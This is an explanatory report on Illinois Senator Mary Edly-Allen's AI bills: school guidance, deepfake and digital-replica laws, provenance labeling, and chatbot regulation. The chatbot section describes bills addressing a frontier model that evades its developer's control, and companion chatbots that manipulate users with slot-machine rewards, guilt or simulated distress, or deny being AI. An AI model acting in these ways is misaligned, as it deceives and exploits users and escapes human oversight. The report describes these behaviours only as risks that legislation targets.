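# Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen's legislation on artificial intelligence: schools, deepfakes, chatbots and frontier models

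## Who is Mary Edly-Allen, and what has she done about AI in schools?

Mary Edly-Allen is a Democratic state senator from Lake County, Illinois, north of Chicago. Since 2023 she has carried bills on deepfakes and digital replicas (computer-made versions of a real person's voice, image or likeness), companion chatbots, and, in the AI Safety Measures Act, the companies that train the largest AI models.

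She came to politics from education. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Mary Edly-Allen (D)*, her official member page, she has a bachelor's degree in education from Northeastern Illinois University and a master's in curriculum and instruction, with bilingual certification, from National Louis University. When the biography on that page was written, apparently around the time she won her Senate seat, she was assistant director of adult education at Mundelein High School and taught night classes to English learners. She also co-founded an educational nonprofit, Foundation46, and has served on the board of the Illinois Science Olympiad. She represented the 51st District in the Illinois House during the 101st General Assembly (2019–2020). She was elected to the Senate in 2022, took her seat for the 31st District in 2023, and sits in the 104th General Assembly (2025–2026).

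Mary Edly-Allen is a former teacher who writes AI bills, but other legislators led the state's 2025 law on AI guidance for schools, its 2025 law on AI fakes in cyberbullying and its 2026 law on AI in teacher evaluations. Edly-Allen voted for the guidance bill in committee and signed on to the cyberbullying bill the day the Senate passed it.

### How an Illinois bill becomes law, or stalls

A bill needs a chief sponsor to lead it in each chamber, so when a House bill reaches the Senate, a senator has to take it up. Co-sponsors add their names in support but don't lead the bill. In the official records, "alternate" marks a sponsor in the second chamber, and a "chief co-sponsor" is still a co-sponsor, though listed higher than the others.

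The guidance law began as Senate Bill (SB) 1920, which Sen. Doris Turner, a Springfield Democrat, filed on February 6, 2025. The Assignments Committee, which controls the flow of bills in the Senate, sent it to the Education Committee, which approved it 14–0. After second reading, the stage for floor amendments, the Senate passed the bill 54–0 at third reading on April 3. The House took it through the same stages, with its Rules Committee in place of Assignments, but changed the text, so the Senate had to vote on accepting the changes, a step called concurrence. Senators concurred on May 31 and the governor signed the bill on August 15, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1920* (2025), the bill's official history. It became Public Act 104-0399, numbered for the 104th General Assembly, which passed it.

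Bills that fail in Illinois usually miss a deadline rather than lose a vote. The Senate sends these bills back to its Assignments Committee and marks them "Re-referred to Assignments". The House sends them back to its Rules Committee. Leaders can still revive a stalled bill, and some move again months later.

A pending bill cannot carry over from one two-year General Assembly to the next. *Legislative Research*, from the state bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists "Session Sine Die" on January 7, 2025, as the last entry for SB 416 of 2023–24, meaning that the legislature adjourned for good and the bill died. Bills still pending when the 104th General Assembly ends in January 2027 will die the same way, and their sponsors will have to file them again.

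That old SB 416 was also a shell bill. It made a technical change to the short-title section of the Judicial Privacy Act and served only as a placeholder whose text a sponsor could later replace by amendment. Shells let legislators introduce new subjects late in a session. The bills in the Senate's AI package of May 2026 are numbered between 315 and 416, but the numbers of newly filed Senate bills had passed 4,100 by March, so the sponsors almost certainly used shells from early 2025.

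### The 2025 law on AI guidance

Turner's bill, SB 1920, was about teaching American Sign Language, not AI, when the Senate first passed it. On May 14, 2025, Rep. Laura Faver Dias, by then its chief House sponsor, filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with a version that kept a sign-language provision and added the AI guidance. The House passed that version 74–34, and the bill met no other real opposition.

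Four days later, on May 27, the Senate Education Committee, on which Edly-Allen sat, considered the House changes. The roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1920* (2025) lists her among 14 senators in favor, with none against and one not voting. The full Senate then concurred 56–0. Edly-Allen did not sponsor the bill; Turner's Senate co-sponsors were Lakesia Collins, Mike Simmons and Robert Martwick. Her committee vote is evidence that she agreed with the measure, but hardly of anything more.

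An earlier bill on AI in schools, SB 1556, came from Sen. Meg Loughran Cappel, not Edly-Allen. It would have created a State Instructional Technology Advisory Board and required the State Board of Education to write standards for the safety, transparency, data privacy and educational quality of AI products in schools. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1556* (2025) shows the bill stalled in the Assignments Committee from April 11, 2025, about a month before Faver Dias filed her amendment.

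The law that did pass asks for much less. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0399*, the State Board had to develop and publish guidance by July 1, 2026, and districts have no duty to follow it. The required subjects include:

- basic concepts such as machine learning and computer vision;
- uses of AI that preserve the human relationships in teaching;
- how to evaluate bias, privacy, transparency and risk;
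- the federal and state statutes on student data;
- ways to teach students about AI and its responsible use;
- support for English learners and students with disabilities.

Edly-Allen taught English learners, but the clause about them came from Faver Dias's amendment. The state superintendent may convene a council, which replaces SB 1556's advisory board and must include at least two practicing classroom teachers.

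The same act also makes a smaller change that is closer to Edly-Allen's other work. Illinois districts already had to teach internet safety every year in grades 3 through 12. The recommended topics now include the creation and distribution of false AI-made representations of people, including sexually explicit ones. School boards still decide how much of this to teach.

State Superintendent Tony Sanders addressed the guidance to the governor and legislative leaders in a memo dated June 30, 2026, a day before the deadline. The memo opens Sanders (2026), *Statewide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Board released the guidance to the public on July 9, so it was about a week late if "publish" means public release.

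The Illinois State Board of Education's *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026) sets out four tenets: teaching and learning rest on human relationships; schools have academic, developmental and civic purposes; AI is a means and never an end in itself; and effective use needs a deliberate purpose and oversight that each district works out. The guidance offers model policy resources, case studies and practical tools, but creates no statewide mandates. The Board promised free training during the 2026–27 school year. The announcement quotes only one legislator, Turner.

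The document is 409 pages long, according to *Illinois State Board of Education issues AI guidance* (Hancock, 2026), a report for the news service Capitol News Illinois. Hancock found the document dense with academic language but saw some usable advice in it, such as questions for teachers choosing a product, including what learning problem it is meant to solve and what they would do if AI were unavailable tomorrow. The Board disclosed that it used ChatGPT, and to a lesser extent Claude and Gemini, for its first drafts. Bill Curtin of Teach Plus, an advocacy group that had pushed for the guidance, thought the disclosure was a good model for schools.

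Teach Plus and the Illinois Digital Educator Alliance surveyed Illinois educators in 2024. The educators worried that misuse of AI would damage learning, endanger student privacy and expose students to wrong or harmful information, and one complained that schools had no policy. Guidance with no binding rules is a modest response to these concerns. Most states had already issued similar recommendations, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois teachers get guidance on how to use AI in schools* (2026).

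### Digital replicas and cyberbullying

House Bill (HB) 3851 is the school AI law that Edly-Allen did co-sponsor. Rep. Janet Yang Rohr filed it in February 2025, and Loughran Cappel was its chief Senate sponsor from the day it arrived there. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3851* (2025) shows that Edly-Allen became an alternate chief co-sponsor on May 30, 2025, the day the Senate passed the bill 57–0. The text was final by then, as Loughran Cappel had filed both Senate amendments more than two weeks earlier.

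Yang Rohr's original text would have counted any online posting of a digital replica as cyberbullying. Read literally, it could have covered a harmless parody or a student's AI portrait of a willing friend. The Senate amendments require that the replica be unauthorized, meaning that the person it depicts did not consent, and that the posting have one of the effects that already define bullying in Illinois law.

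The bill became the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0338*, which lists four such effects. The conduct must put a student in reasonable fear of harm to person or property, have a substantially detrimental effect on the student's physical or mental health, substantially interfere with academic performance, or substantially interfere with the student's ability to take part in what the school provides. Conduct also qualifies if someone could reasonably have predicted that it would have one of these effects. The rule on replicas applies from the 2026–27 school year. The act also adds posting or distributing sexually explicit images to the forms of bullying.

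The change brings AI fakes under the bullying policy that every district, charter school and non-public, non-sectarian school must already keep. The school must tell the parents of the students involved within 24 hours of learning of their involvement, and make all reasonable efforts to finish investigating within 10 school days of the report. If a student makes and sends the fake at home on a personal phone, the school has authority only if the bullying causes a substantial disruption at school and a teacher or administrator has received a report of it. Schools do not have to monitor what students do elsewhere.

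Edly-Allen supported HB 3851, the cyberbullying law, but the law is not hers. She had been working on deepfakes since 2023, and her support fits that interest. HB 3851 takes its definition of a digital replica from the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, an Illinois law on contracts.

### The school bills of 2026

On May 13, 2026, Senate Democrats announced a package of eight bills, most of them about AI. Edly-Allen's was SB 315, on large AI developers. Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, reported that other senators had the two bills on schools: Sen. Karina Villa had SB 415, on facial recognition, and Martwick had SB 416, on AI in the classroom.

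The committee version of SB 416 barred teachers from using AI to assign grades and required school boards to approve any use of AI on students or their work, under a policy due by the 2026–27 school year. Martwick argued that AI grading has built-in bias and that education should be a collaboration between people. The version the Senate passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0416*, limits the ban to tasks that require professional judgment, which seems to allow software that scores multiple-choice tests. Districts would also have to give their schools a list of approved AI models each year, and would have until 2027–28 to adopt the policy.

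Only the Senate had passed the bill when the Illinois Senate Democrats published *Martwick's measure to keep artificial intelligence from grading student work passes*, so the title is easy to misread. According to LegiScan, the House returned the bill to the Rules Committee on May 31, 2026. It will die in January 2027 if it is still there.

Senator Karina Villa's SB 415 drew more argument. She said students in her district worried about cameras capturing their biometric data, which includes body measurements such as face scans that can identify a person. Senate Minority Leader John Curran, a Republican, replied that school security was a higher priority for him, but he and his colleagues voted to send the bill to the floor. The version that then passed the Senate would stop districts from acquiring or using biometric systems except for legitimate instructional purposes, according to Villa's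 *Villa measure to protect students' biometric data passes Senate*.

Edly-Allen had backed this idea before, as a co-sponsor of Villa's earlier SB 1239. As first written, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1239* (2025) would have banned districts from buying or using biometric systems on students. The bill stalled in April 2025. She also co-sponsored Martwick's SB 3735, a bill on educational technology and biometric information that went to the Senate's panel on AI and social media in February 2026.

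One school AI bill, SB 2909, did become law that year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 10, 2026, the day after the State Board released its guidance, according to the law firm Franczek's *New Artificial Intelligence Developments for Illinois Schools* (2026). Starting July 1, 2027, it bars administrators from using AI to assign scores or other ratings in teacher evaluations. F3 Law's *Illinois AI Guidance for PreK-12 Schools* (2026) mentions a similar prohibition on teachers. Edly-Allen had not sponsored or co-sponsored the bill as of May 7, 2026.

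Her list of bills for the 104th General Assembly, as of that date, included many on AI and many on education. She was chief sponsor of bills on AI safety, companion chatbots, provenance data (information attached to a file about where it came from), AI product liability and AI in election advertising. Her school bills included one that reorganized the School Code's mandates and one on gifted and talented students, both now law, along with proposals for English-learner grants. Judging by the titles, none of her bills covered both subjects. The list predates the May package and does not include SB 315, so it does not show whether she later added her name to SB 415 or SB 416.

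### The AI task force

Before any of these bills, the legislature had created a task force to study generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Rep. Abdelnasser Rashid filed HB 3563 in February 2023 to establish the Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force, with support from the state's Department of Innovation and Technology. Sen. Robert Peters led the bill in the Senate. No one in either chamber voted against it, and it became Public Act 103-0451 on August 4, 2023. The act required the task force to meet at least five times and report to the governor and General Assembly by December 31, 2024. Senate amendments added the attorney general and the state's chief information security officer, or their designees, to the task force.

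The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3563* (2023) does not list Edly-Allen as a sponsor. The Senate sponsors listed after Peters are Steve Stadelman, Laura Ellman and Willie Preston. The task force met five times in 2024 and issued a report that December that included recommendations on schools. The report does not list her as a member, and there is no known record of her testifying before the task force.

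Rashid then tried to keep the task force going. HB 3646, which he filed in February 2025 and handed to Rep. Norma Hernandez in April, would have let the members meet as often as they needed, in person or online, and report periodically instead of once. The House passed it 111–0 on April 11. Peters took it up in the Senate, where it went to the Executive Committee and got two deadline extensions, the second to June 1. The committee never voted on it, and the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3646* (2025) is its return to Assignments on June 2. In spring 2026, a Senate subcommittee held nearly 11 hours of hearings on dozens of AI bills, and the May package came partly out of those hearings.

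## What do her deepfake and digital replica laws do?

Edly-Allen was chief Senate sponsor of five laws on deepfakes and digital replicas between 2023 and 2025. Four of them began as House bills by Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, a Democrat and lawyer from Glenview. The laws let people sue over fake sexual images and over unauthorized replicas in sound recordings and videos. They also void some contract terms that sign away a performer's voice or likeness. Edly-Allen's broader proposal, a right to sue over harmful fakes of almost any kind, failed twice.

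### The Digital Forgeries bill and HB 2123

In 2018, Edly-Allen won an Illinois House seat whose previous holder had resigned in a scandal over naked pictures of women posted without their consent. Before her work on deepfakes, she sponsored the 2019 law that lets victims of such "revenge porn" sue for damages, according to WTTW News' *Illinois Bills Look to Crack Down on Deepfakes and Doxing*.

Her first deepfake bill, SB 1392, was much wider. The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Forgeries Act* (2023), the text of that bill, defined a digital forgery as any audio or visual material made or altered to look like a realistic record of a person's speech, conduct, appearance or absence. The person depicted could sue anyone who knowingly distributed a forgery without consent, and anyone who made or commissioned one in order to distribute it. The plaintiff also had to show a bad purpose, such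 as harassment, extortion or interference with an election, or reckless disregard of the harm. A clear label protected the maker unless the material was sexual.

Matthew Kugler, a Northwestern University law professor who helped shape the language, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2023 that the bill was constitutional, the news service The Center Square reported. Sen. Jil Tracy, a Quincy Republican, asked whether it would let candidates sue over campaign ads. Kugler replied that political satire fails if it is so persuasive that viewers don't recognize it as satire. His reply addressed parody but didn't really answer Tracy's question, and nothing in the bill's text excluded candidates. At the same hearing, Edly-Allen said the targets of deepfake pornography "are disproportionately women and LGBTQ people."

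The committee approved SB 1392 9–0, and 29 senators co-sponsored it. With Edly-Allen, they made up a majority of the 59-member Senate. But the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on March 31, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 1392* (2023). It almost certainly stalled because Gong-Gershowitz's near-identical HB 2123 had moved further ahead. The House passed HB 2123 109–0 on March 23, and Edly-Allen took it up in the Senate the next day.

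On April 20 she narrowed the bill with an amendment that deleted the whole Digital Forgeries Act and instead added fake sexual images to the 2019 law, as Plural Policy's *Digital Forgeries Act* (2023) shows. The ACLU of Illinois had opposed the original bill, which also alarmed motion picture and cable groups. In Schoonover and Adams's *Victims of 'deepfake porn' and 'doxing' could have right to sue* (2023), the ACLU's Ed Yohnka called the bill "markedly improved" but still worried about free speech, because a judge could issue a temporary restraining order before deciding the case. His colleague Angela Inzano told WTTW that the bill also lowered the legal thresholds in the existing statute. The amendment did let victims sue people who had recklessly disregarded the possibility that there was no consent.

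Despite those objections, few legislators voted against the bill. The Senate passed it 56–0 on May 11 and the House accepted the changes 113–0 on May 17, though four members of a House committee had voted against accepting them, according to LegiScan's *IL HB2123* (2023). The governor signed the bill on July 28, 2023, and it took effect on January 1, 2024, as Public Act 103-0294.

The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0294*, differs from SB 1392 in several ways. It covers only sexual images, so it excludes a fake recording of someone making a racist remark. The defendant must have intentionally disseminated the fake or threatened to; making or commissioning it is not enough. But the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a malicious purpose. The plaintiff must be identifiable and have suffered harm, which can be emotional distress alone. The defendant must be over 18 and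 must have known, or recklessly disregarded the possibility, that the plaintiff was identifiable and had not consented, and that the image was private or altered. Labeling the image as fake is no defense.

Edly-Allen's press office announced the signing with a description of the bill as Gong-Gershowitz introduced it, before Edly-Allen's amendment. The announcement, the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Measure to crack down on harmful deepfakes signed into law* (2023), described a right to sue anyone who "creates or solicits" a digital forgery.

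Edly-Allen argued for the law by pointing to the harm deepfakes do to women. "This is a way to silence women," she told Schoonover and Adams. She called deepfakes "a way to deploy gender-based violence" in the Daily Herald's *Edly-Allen passes measure to crack down on harmful 'deepfakes'*. She told WTTW that fake videos have real emotional effects, and listed lost jobs, disrupted education, social isolation, PTSD and suicide among the consequences.

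### A face-swap video under the law

HB 2123 had a flaw that affected the most common type of deepfake, the face swap. It gave the right to sue to a "depicted individual", which the 2019 law defined as someone whose body appears in a private sexual image. In a face swap, only the face is the victim's, so a defendant could have argued that the victim was not the "depicted individual".

Edly-Allen fixed this within months by taking over SB 382, a shell bill that Senate President Don Harmon had filed in February 2023, and rewriting it in October. It passed the Senate 57–0 and the House 114–0, and the governor signed it on December 8, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0382* (2023). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0571* changed "body" to "face or body" and added a definition of a digitally altered sexual image. To qualify, the image must falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person,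 which might exclude a crude paste-up. The law's exceptions, such as good-faith use by police or in court, now also apply to fakes.

Suppose a 25-year-old man puts his former girlfriend's face on a pornographic video and sends it to three friends. She is a private person, and nobody else has seen the video. She can sue him under the statute as codified in Justia's *Civil Remedies for Nonconsensual Dissemination of Private Sexual Images Act* (2023). The video falsely appears to show her in a sexual act, her face identifies her, and sending it to even one other person counts as dissemination. She could sue even if she had agreed to let him make it, because consent to making an image does not by itself establish consent to sharing it.

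A victim who sues could recover the greater of her proven losses, including emotional distress, and statutory damages of up to $10,000. The court could also award her any money the defendant made from the video, punitive damages and legal fees, and order the defendant to stop showing it. She may sue under a pseudonym and ask the court to redact details that identify her; the defendant can then ask for the same protection. She has two years to sue from when she discovered the video or should have discovered it. If she was a minor at the time, the two years start only when she becomes an adult.

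If the man made the video and kept it to himself, she would have no claim under this Act, although a threat to send it would give her one. She also couldn't sue him under the Act if he were 17, and the 2025 cyberbullying law might be more useful if both were at school. He could try to show that the video related to a matter of public concern, but that would be hopeless here. Even if she were a public figure, neither her fame nor a political message attached to the video would establish public concern on its own.

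The woman would have a harder time suing the platform that carried the video. HB 2123 deleted a sentence that protected online services from liability for other people's content, but a federal law, Section 230, still gives them much the same protection. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 adds criminal penalties and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to a guide from the identity-verification company Shufti Pro. The woman could use that law to get the video off a website and the Illinois law to get money from the man. A 2022 federal law also lets people sue over real intimate images, so the guide's claim that only the Illinois law gives victims a direct right to sue is too broad.

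Edly-Allen had only a small part in HB 3671, another state law on the subject. It lets prosecutors try the crime of sharing private sexual images either where the offense occurred or in the victim's home county. Sen. Suzy Glowiak Hilton led the bill in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3671* (2025) lists Edly-Allen as a co-sponsor from May 22, 2025, the day the Senate passed the bill 58–0.

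### The second attempt at a broad law

Edly-Allen described HB 2123 as a first step when it passed. "It can't just be legislation," she told Schoonover and Adams. "We also need literacy in schools." On January 17, 2024, less than three weeks after HB 2123 took effect, she filed SB 2786, another Digital Forgeries Act.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Forgeries Act* (2024), SB 2786, would have restored most of what her amendment had removed: audio, nonsexual fakes, and lawsuits against people who make or commission a forgery with intent to distribute it. But unlike SB 1392, it would have applied only to material made or altered with AI. As before, a clear notice that the material was AI-made or not authentic would have protected its maker, and the new text named parody and satire as examples. This protection again excluded sexual images.

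The changes seem to respond to the speech objections raised in 2023. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 2786* (2024) shows that the bill had no co-sponsors, received no hearing and never left the Assignments Committee. It died on January 7, 2025. Gong-Gershowitz had filed a House version, HB 4763, in February 2024.

### Digital replicas and the right of publicity

In 2024, HB 4875 added a separate rule for digital replicas to Illinois's Right of Publicity Act. Since 1999, the act had required written consent to use a person's identity for commercial purposes, during life and for 50 years after death, according to IPWatchdog's *Illinois Becomes Second State to Ban Unauthorized Digital Replicas* (2024). Edly-Allen was again the chief Senate sponsor. The bill became Public Act 103-0836 on August 9 and took effect on January 1, 2025.

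AGORA's *Illinois HB 4875 (Publicity Act)* (2024) defines a digital replica as a newly created electronic representation of a real person's voice, image or likeness, made with AI or other technology. It must be part of a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person did not perform or appear, and a reasonable person must believe it is that individual. A human impressionist is therefore not a replica, and a single still picture probably isn't one either.

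Nobody may knowingly distribute such a recording to the general public with actual knowledge that it contains a replica made without consent. This rule, unlike the 1999 one, doesn't require a commercial purpose, and it protects everyone, not only performers. HB 4875 therefore covers some of what SB 2786 would have covered. It could apply to a fake video of a shopkeeper confessing to fraud if someone posts the video publicly. The woman in the face-swap example could use it too, but only if her ex had shared the video publicly.

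The person replicated, their heirs, and anyone to whom they have transferred the rights in writing can sue. A record company can also sue if it has an exclusive contract with the recording artist who was replicated. HB 4875 did not change the damages section of the 1999 Act, which lets a plaintiff recover either $1,000 or actual damages plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater, and punitive damages if the violation was willful. The advocacy group Without My Consent notes that plaintiffs must prove the profits came directly from the unauthorized use, which could be difficult for a song that earned a little money on several services.

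The exceptions to the replica rule are broad:

- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, and any political campaign;
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- documentaries, docudramas and biographical works, unless the replica gives the false impression of an authentic recording or of the person's participation;
- works of political, educational or newsworthy value, unless the maker intends that kind of false impression and creates it.

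The final version of the bill also narrowed liability for intermediaries. The introduced version would have made people liable for helping someone else break the rule if they had "reason to know" about it, according to LegiScan's *IL HB4875* (2024), while the final version requires actual knowledge. Companies that only store or transmit content aren't liable if they don't know about the replica and haven't willfully ignored the signs, or if they remove it quickly once they find out. Federal law has a similar system for online copyright complaints.

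In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen leads measure to protect people from deceptive AI* (2024), Edly-Allen thanked the Motion Picture Association (MPA) and two technology industry groups, TechNet and the Software Alliance, for working on the measure. She didn't say what each had asked for, but the safe harbor and the exceptions for films are plainly in their interest. She said AI could do much good, but "guardrails are necessary to protect artists and the general public."

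Musicians lobbied for the bill. Two board members of the Recording Academy's Chicago chapter testified at hearings in March 2024, and the Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, sent members of the chapter to Springfield in April. One of the two who testified, Dani Deahl, said she had heard an AI copy of her own voice deliver messages she never endorsed. Illinois became the second state with such a law, after Tennessee, which passed the ELVIS Act.

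### Contracts that sign a voice away

A consent rule does little for a performer who has already consented in the small print. That is the subject of HB 4762, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, which the governor signed on the same day as HB 4875. It gives nobody a claim against strangers who copy a voice. It voids a term in a contract for personal or professional services if the term meets all three of these conditions:

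1. It allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It has no reasonably specific description of how the other side will use the replica.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a labor union represented the person in the way that the Act specifies.

Gong-Gershowitz's first draft was stricter, as it would have applied to existing contracts and required a term to "clearly define and detail" every proposed use. BillSponsor's *Illinois House Bill 4762* (2024) shows that a House amendment removed the retroactive part, and that Edly-Allen, as chief Senate sponsor, filed the amendment that introduced the looser "reasonably specific" test. The Senate then passed the bill 55–0 and the House agreed 115–0.

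Edly-Allen and Gong-Gershowitz revised the Act a year later with HB 3178. The bill passed by votes of 114–0 and 58–0, and the governor signed it on August 15, 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB3178*, 2025). In a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats (2025), Edly-Allen presented it as a clarification, with language that both the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the MPA had approved.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0282* makes substantive changes, and the main ones favor producers. A bad term is now void only for new replica performances recorded on or after January 1, 2026. A vague description no longer voids a term if the uses fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original photography or soundtrack. A performer's exclusivity promises also remain in effect. As the Act now reads, a lawyer counts as representation only if he or she negotiated the replica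 rights and the license is in writing, and a union counts only if its agreement expressly covers replicas.

Under the Act, an artist can sign a contract for an AI project without a lawyer or a union agreement, and the term is valid if it describes the uses specifically enough. The same release wrongly claimed that the Act requires artists to have one or the other when they negotiate.

Suppose a producer trains a model on a singer's albums and, without her permission, releases a new song in her cloned voice that listeners take for hers. She can sue the producer under HB 4875, and so can her record company if it has an exclusive contract with her. A streaming service that didn't know the song was unauthorized isn't liable if it removes the song promptly after she complains. If the song were an obvious parody of her, she would probably lose.

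Now suppose the record company made the song, relying on a clause in her contract that lets it copy her voice "for any purpose". HB 4875 alone won't help her, because she consented. If no lawyer or union represented her, the contract Act may void the clause for songs recorded from 2026 on, and the company would then have distributed a replica without valid consent. If her lawyer negotiated the clause, it remains valid even if it is vague.

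### Bills on labeling AI content

Edly-Allen has also tried to make fakes easier to recognize. SB 1929, which she filed in February 2025, would have required AI companies to attach provenance data to images, video and audio generated entirely by their tools, and to give the public a way to read it. Platforms with at least a million monthly users would have had to keep the data and show either the data or a notice that it existed. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders would have had to let users add it to their own recordings. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Provenance Data Requirements Act* (2025), has no penalty clause. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on April 11, 2025.

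Her second version, SB 3263, was far more detailed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Provenance Data Act* (2026) would require AI tools with more than a million monthly users to label all images, video and audio they create. The label would give the company, the model version, the time and a unique identifier, and would have to be very hard to remove, if technically feasible. Large platforms could not knowingly strip labels, and new cameras would add them by default, with an opt-out. To protect privacy, platforms could not keep provenance data that pointed to a particular user.

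The provision on downloadable models might have been the most contentious. It would have barred websites from knowingly offering a model that failed to label its output. This would seriously burden sites that host open-weight models, since anyone can modify those. The attorney general would enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation for AI companies, platforms and device makers. SB 3263 gained seven co-sponsors and received several deadline extensions, but it went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3263* (2026).

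SB 2996 covers election advertising, which HB 4875 does not reach because it exempts political campaigns. Sen. Steve Stadelman, whose similar disclosure bill, SB 150, stalled in April 2025, co-sponsored Edly-Allen's bill. Her March 2026 rewrite, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2996* (2026), would require a clear notice on paid political ads made wholly or substantially with AI, from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it. The State Board of Elections could fine violators up to $250 the first time and $1,000 after that. A candidate featured in someone else's unlabeled ad could ask a court to stop it.

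The duty applies only if the hidden use of AI "may reasonably lead to voter interference, coercion, or intimidation," so a fake clip that just makes an opponent look foolish might need no notice. The bill exempts satire, parody, and businesses regulated by the Federal Communications Commission. Fines this small would hardly deter a well-funded campaign, so the court order is probably the stronger remedy. The bill was in the Senate's Elections subcommittee in late March 2026, with a deadline of April 24, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2996* (2026).

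## What would her chatbot bills require, and what became of them?

On February 3, 2026, Edly-Allen filed two bills on chatbots. SB 3261 would make the largest chatbot companies and AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 3262 would restrict the design of companion chatbots, which keep up a personal or emotional relationship with the user. Neither is known to have left committee. The Senate instead passed SB 316, a narrower bill from Sen. Laura Ellman, a Naperville Democrat. Like SB 3262, it would have chatbots refer suicidal users to a crisis line, but it leaves out the outside audits and limits on manipulative design that Edly-Allen proposed.

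### Safety plans for large chatbots

SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covers two kinds of company. A large chatbot provider has at least $25 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, and runs a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors are likely to use. A large frontier developer has at least $500 million in revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would almost certainly count as both.

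Each company would have to write, publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan". A chatbot provider's plan would describe how the company assesses and reduces risks to children and how it uses outside evaluators. The risk is that the chatbot treats a minor in a way that, if a human did the same, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress.

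A frontier developer's plan would cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An incident would count only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

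In both kinds of plan, the company would also explain how it responds to incidents and makes sure its staff follow the plan. A company that materially changed its plan would have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A provider putting a new model into its chatbot would have to publish summaries of its child-safety assessments by the launch.

The bill's rules for chatbots are mostly about disclosure. It forbids large frontier developers from deploying a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk, but it has no similar ban on chatbots that are dangerous to children. A chatbot provider with a weak plan could comply by following that plan, as long as the provider didn't mislead the public about the risks.

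The definition of a child safety risk also has a gap, because it covers only "a frontier developer's foundation model" in a chatbot that the same developer operates. If a companion app earned $30 million a year and rented its model from OpenAI, its owner could be a large chatbot provider, but under a literal reading of the bill the app would pose no child safety risk. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the $25 million threshold would otherwise have very little effect.

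Chatbot providers would have 15 days to tell the attorney general about a child safety incident. Only death or bodily injury would count as an incident, so a company would have to plan for severe emotional distress but not report it. Frontier developers would also have 15 days to report critical incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If someone's life was in imminent danger, they would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The public could file reports too. Every three months, large frontier developers would send the attorney general a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

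Covered companies could not use a contract or policy to stop employees from making disclosures that the state's Whistleblower Act protects. Large frontier developers would also need an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who raised one, and an annual outside audit. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its plan, whether the plan was too vague to judge, and whether the redactions were reasonable. Chatbot providers would need neither the channel nor the audit. Their maximum penalty would be $50,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for large frontier developers, and only the attorney general could sue.

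Jarrett Catlin of the industry group TechNet told senators in April that smaller companies struggle to follow a patchwork of state laws (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). He also warned that companies might leave Illinois. The patchwork objection is weak against SB 3261, which exempts small companies and would let the attorney general accept compliance with an equivalent law elsewhere, but it is stronger against SB 3262, which has no size threshold.

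### Rules for AI companions

The Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (2026), the text of SB 3262, defines a companion as an application that can produce "adaptive, personalized, and emotionally resonant responses" to sustain a long-term, one-on-one conversational relationship, whatever its maker calls it. The bill presumes that an application is a companion if it remembers past conversations with a user and draws on them later.

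A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by marketing its companion as a productivity tool. But the presumption would also apply to general assistants with a memory feature, such as ChatGPT, and perhaps to a customer-service bot that remembers a complaint. "Emotionally resonant" is vague, and the bill doesn't specify how a company could rebut the presumption.

The bill bans three features by default:

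- rewards or affirmations on an unpredictable schedule, much like a slot machine's, meant to keep the user engaged for longer;
- unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
- material misrepresentations about the product's identity, abilities, training data or non-human status, including in answer to a direct question.

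Adults could turn these features on for themselves, but companies could not provide them to minors. The bill has no provision for parental consent, although Cutinello described it as allowing minors to have the features with an adult's permission.

Companions would also have to tell users that they are talking to an AI product. Text chats would need a persistent notice, and other interactions would need a reminder at least every 30 minutes. Again, only adults could switch the notices off.

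The bill doesn't specify how companies should check ages, and it makes no exception for a company that honestly mistakes a child for an adult. A company that offered the adult settings would have a strong reason to demand identification or a face scan, which would intrude on its users' privacy. It could avoid the problem by not offering those settings at all.

If a user showed signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, the companion would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and offer a national crisis hotline and a crisis text line. Companies would review this protocol every year with a mental health professional or public health organization and tell the attorney general how often it was triggered. An independent auditor would check compliance with the whole act every two years, and the company would publish a summary.

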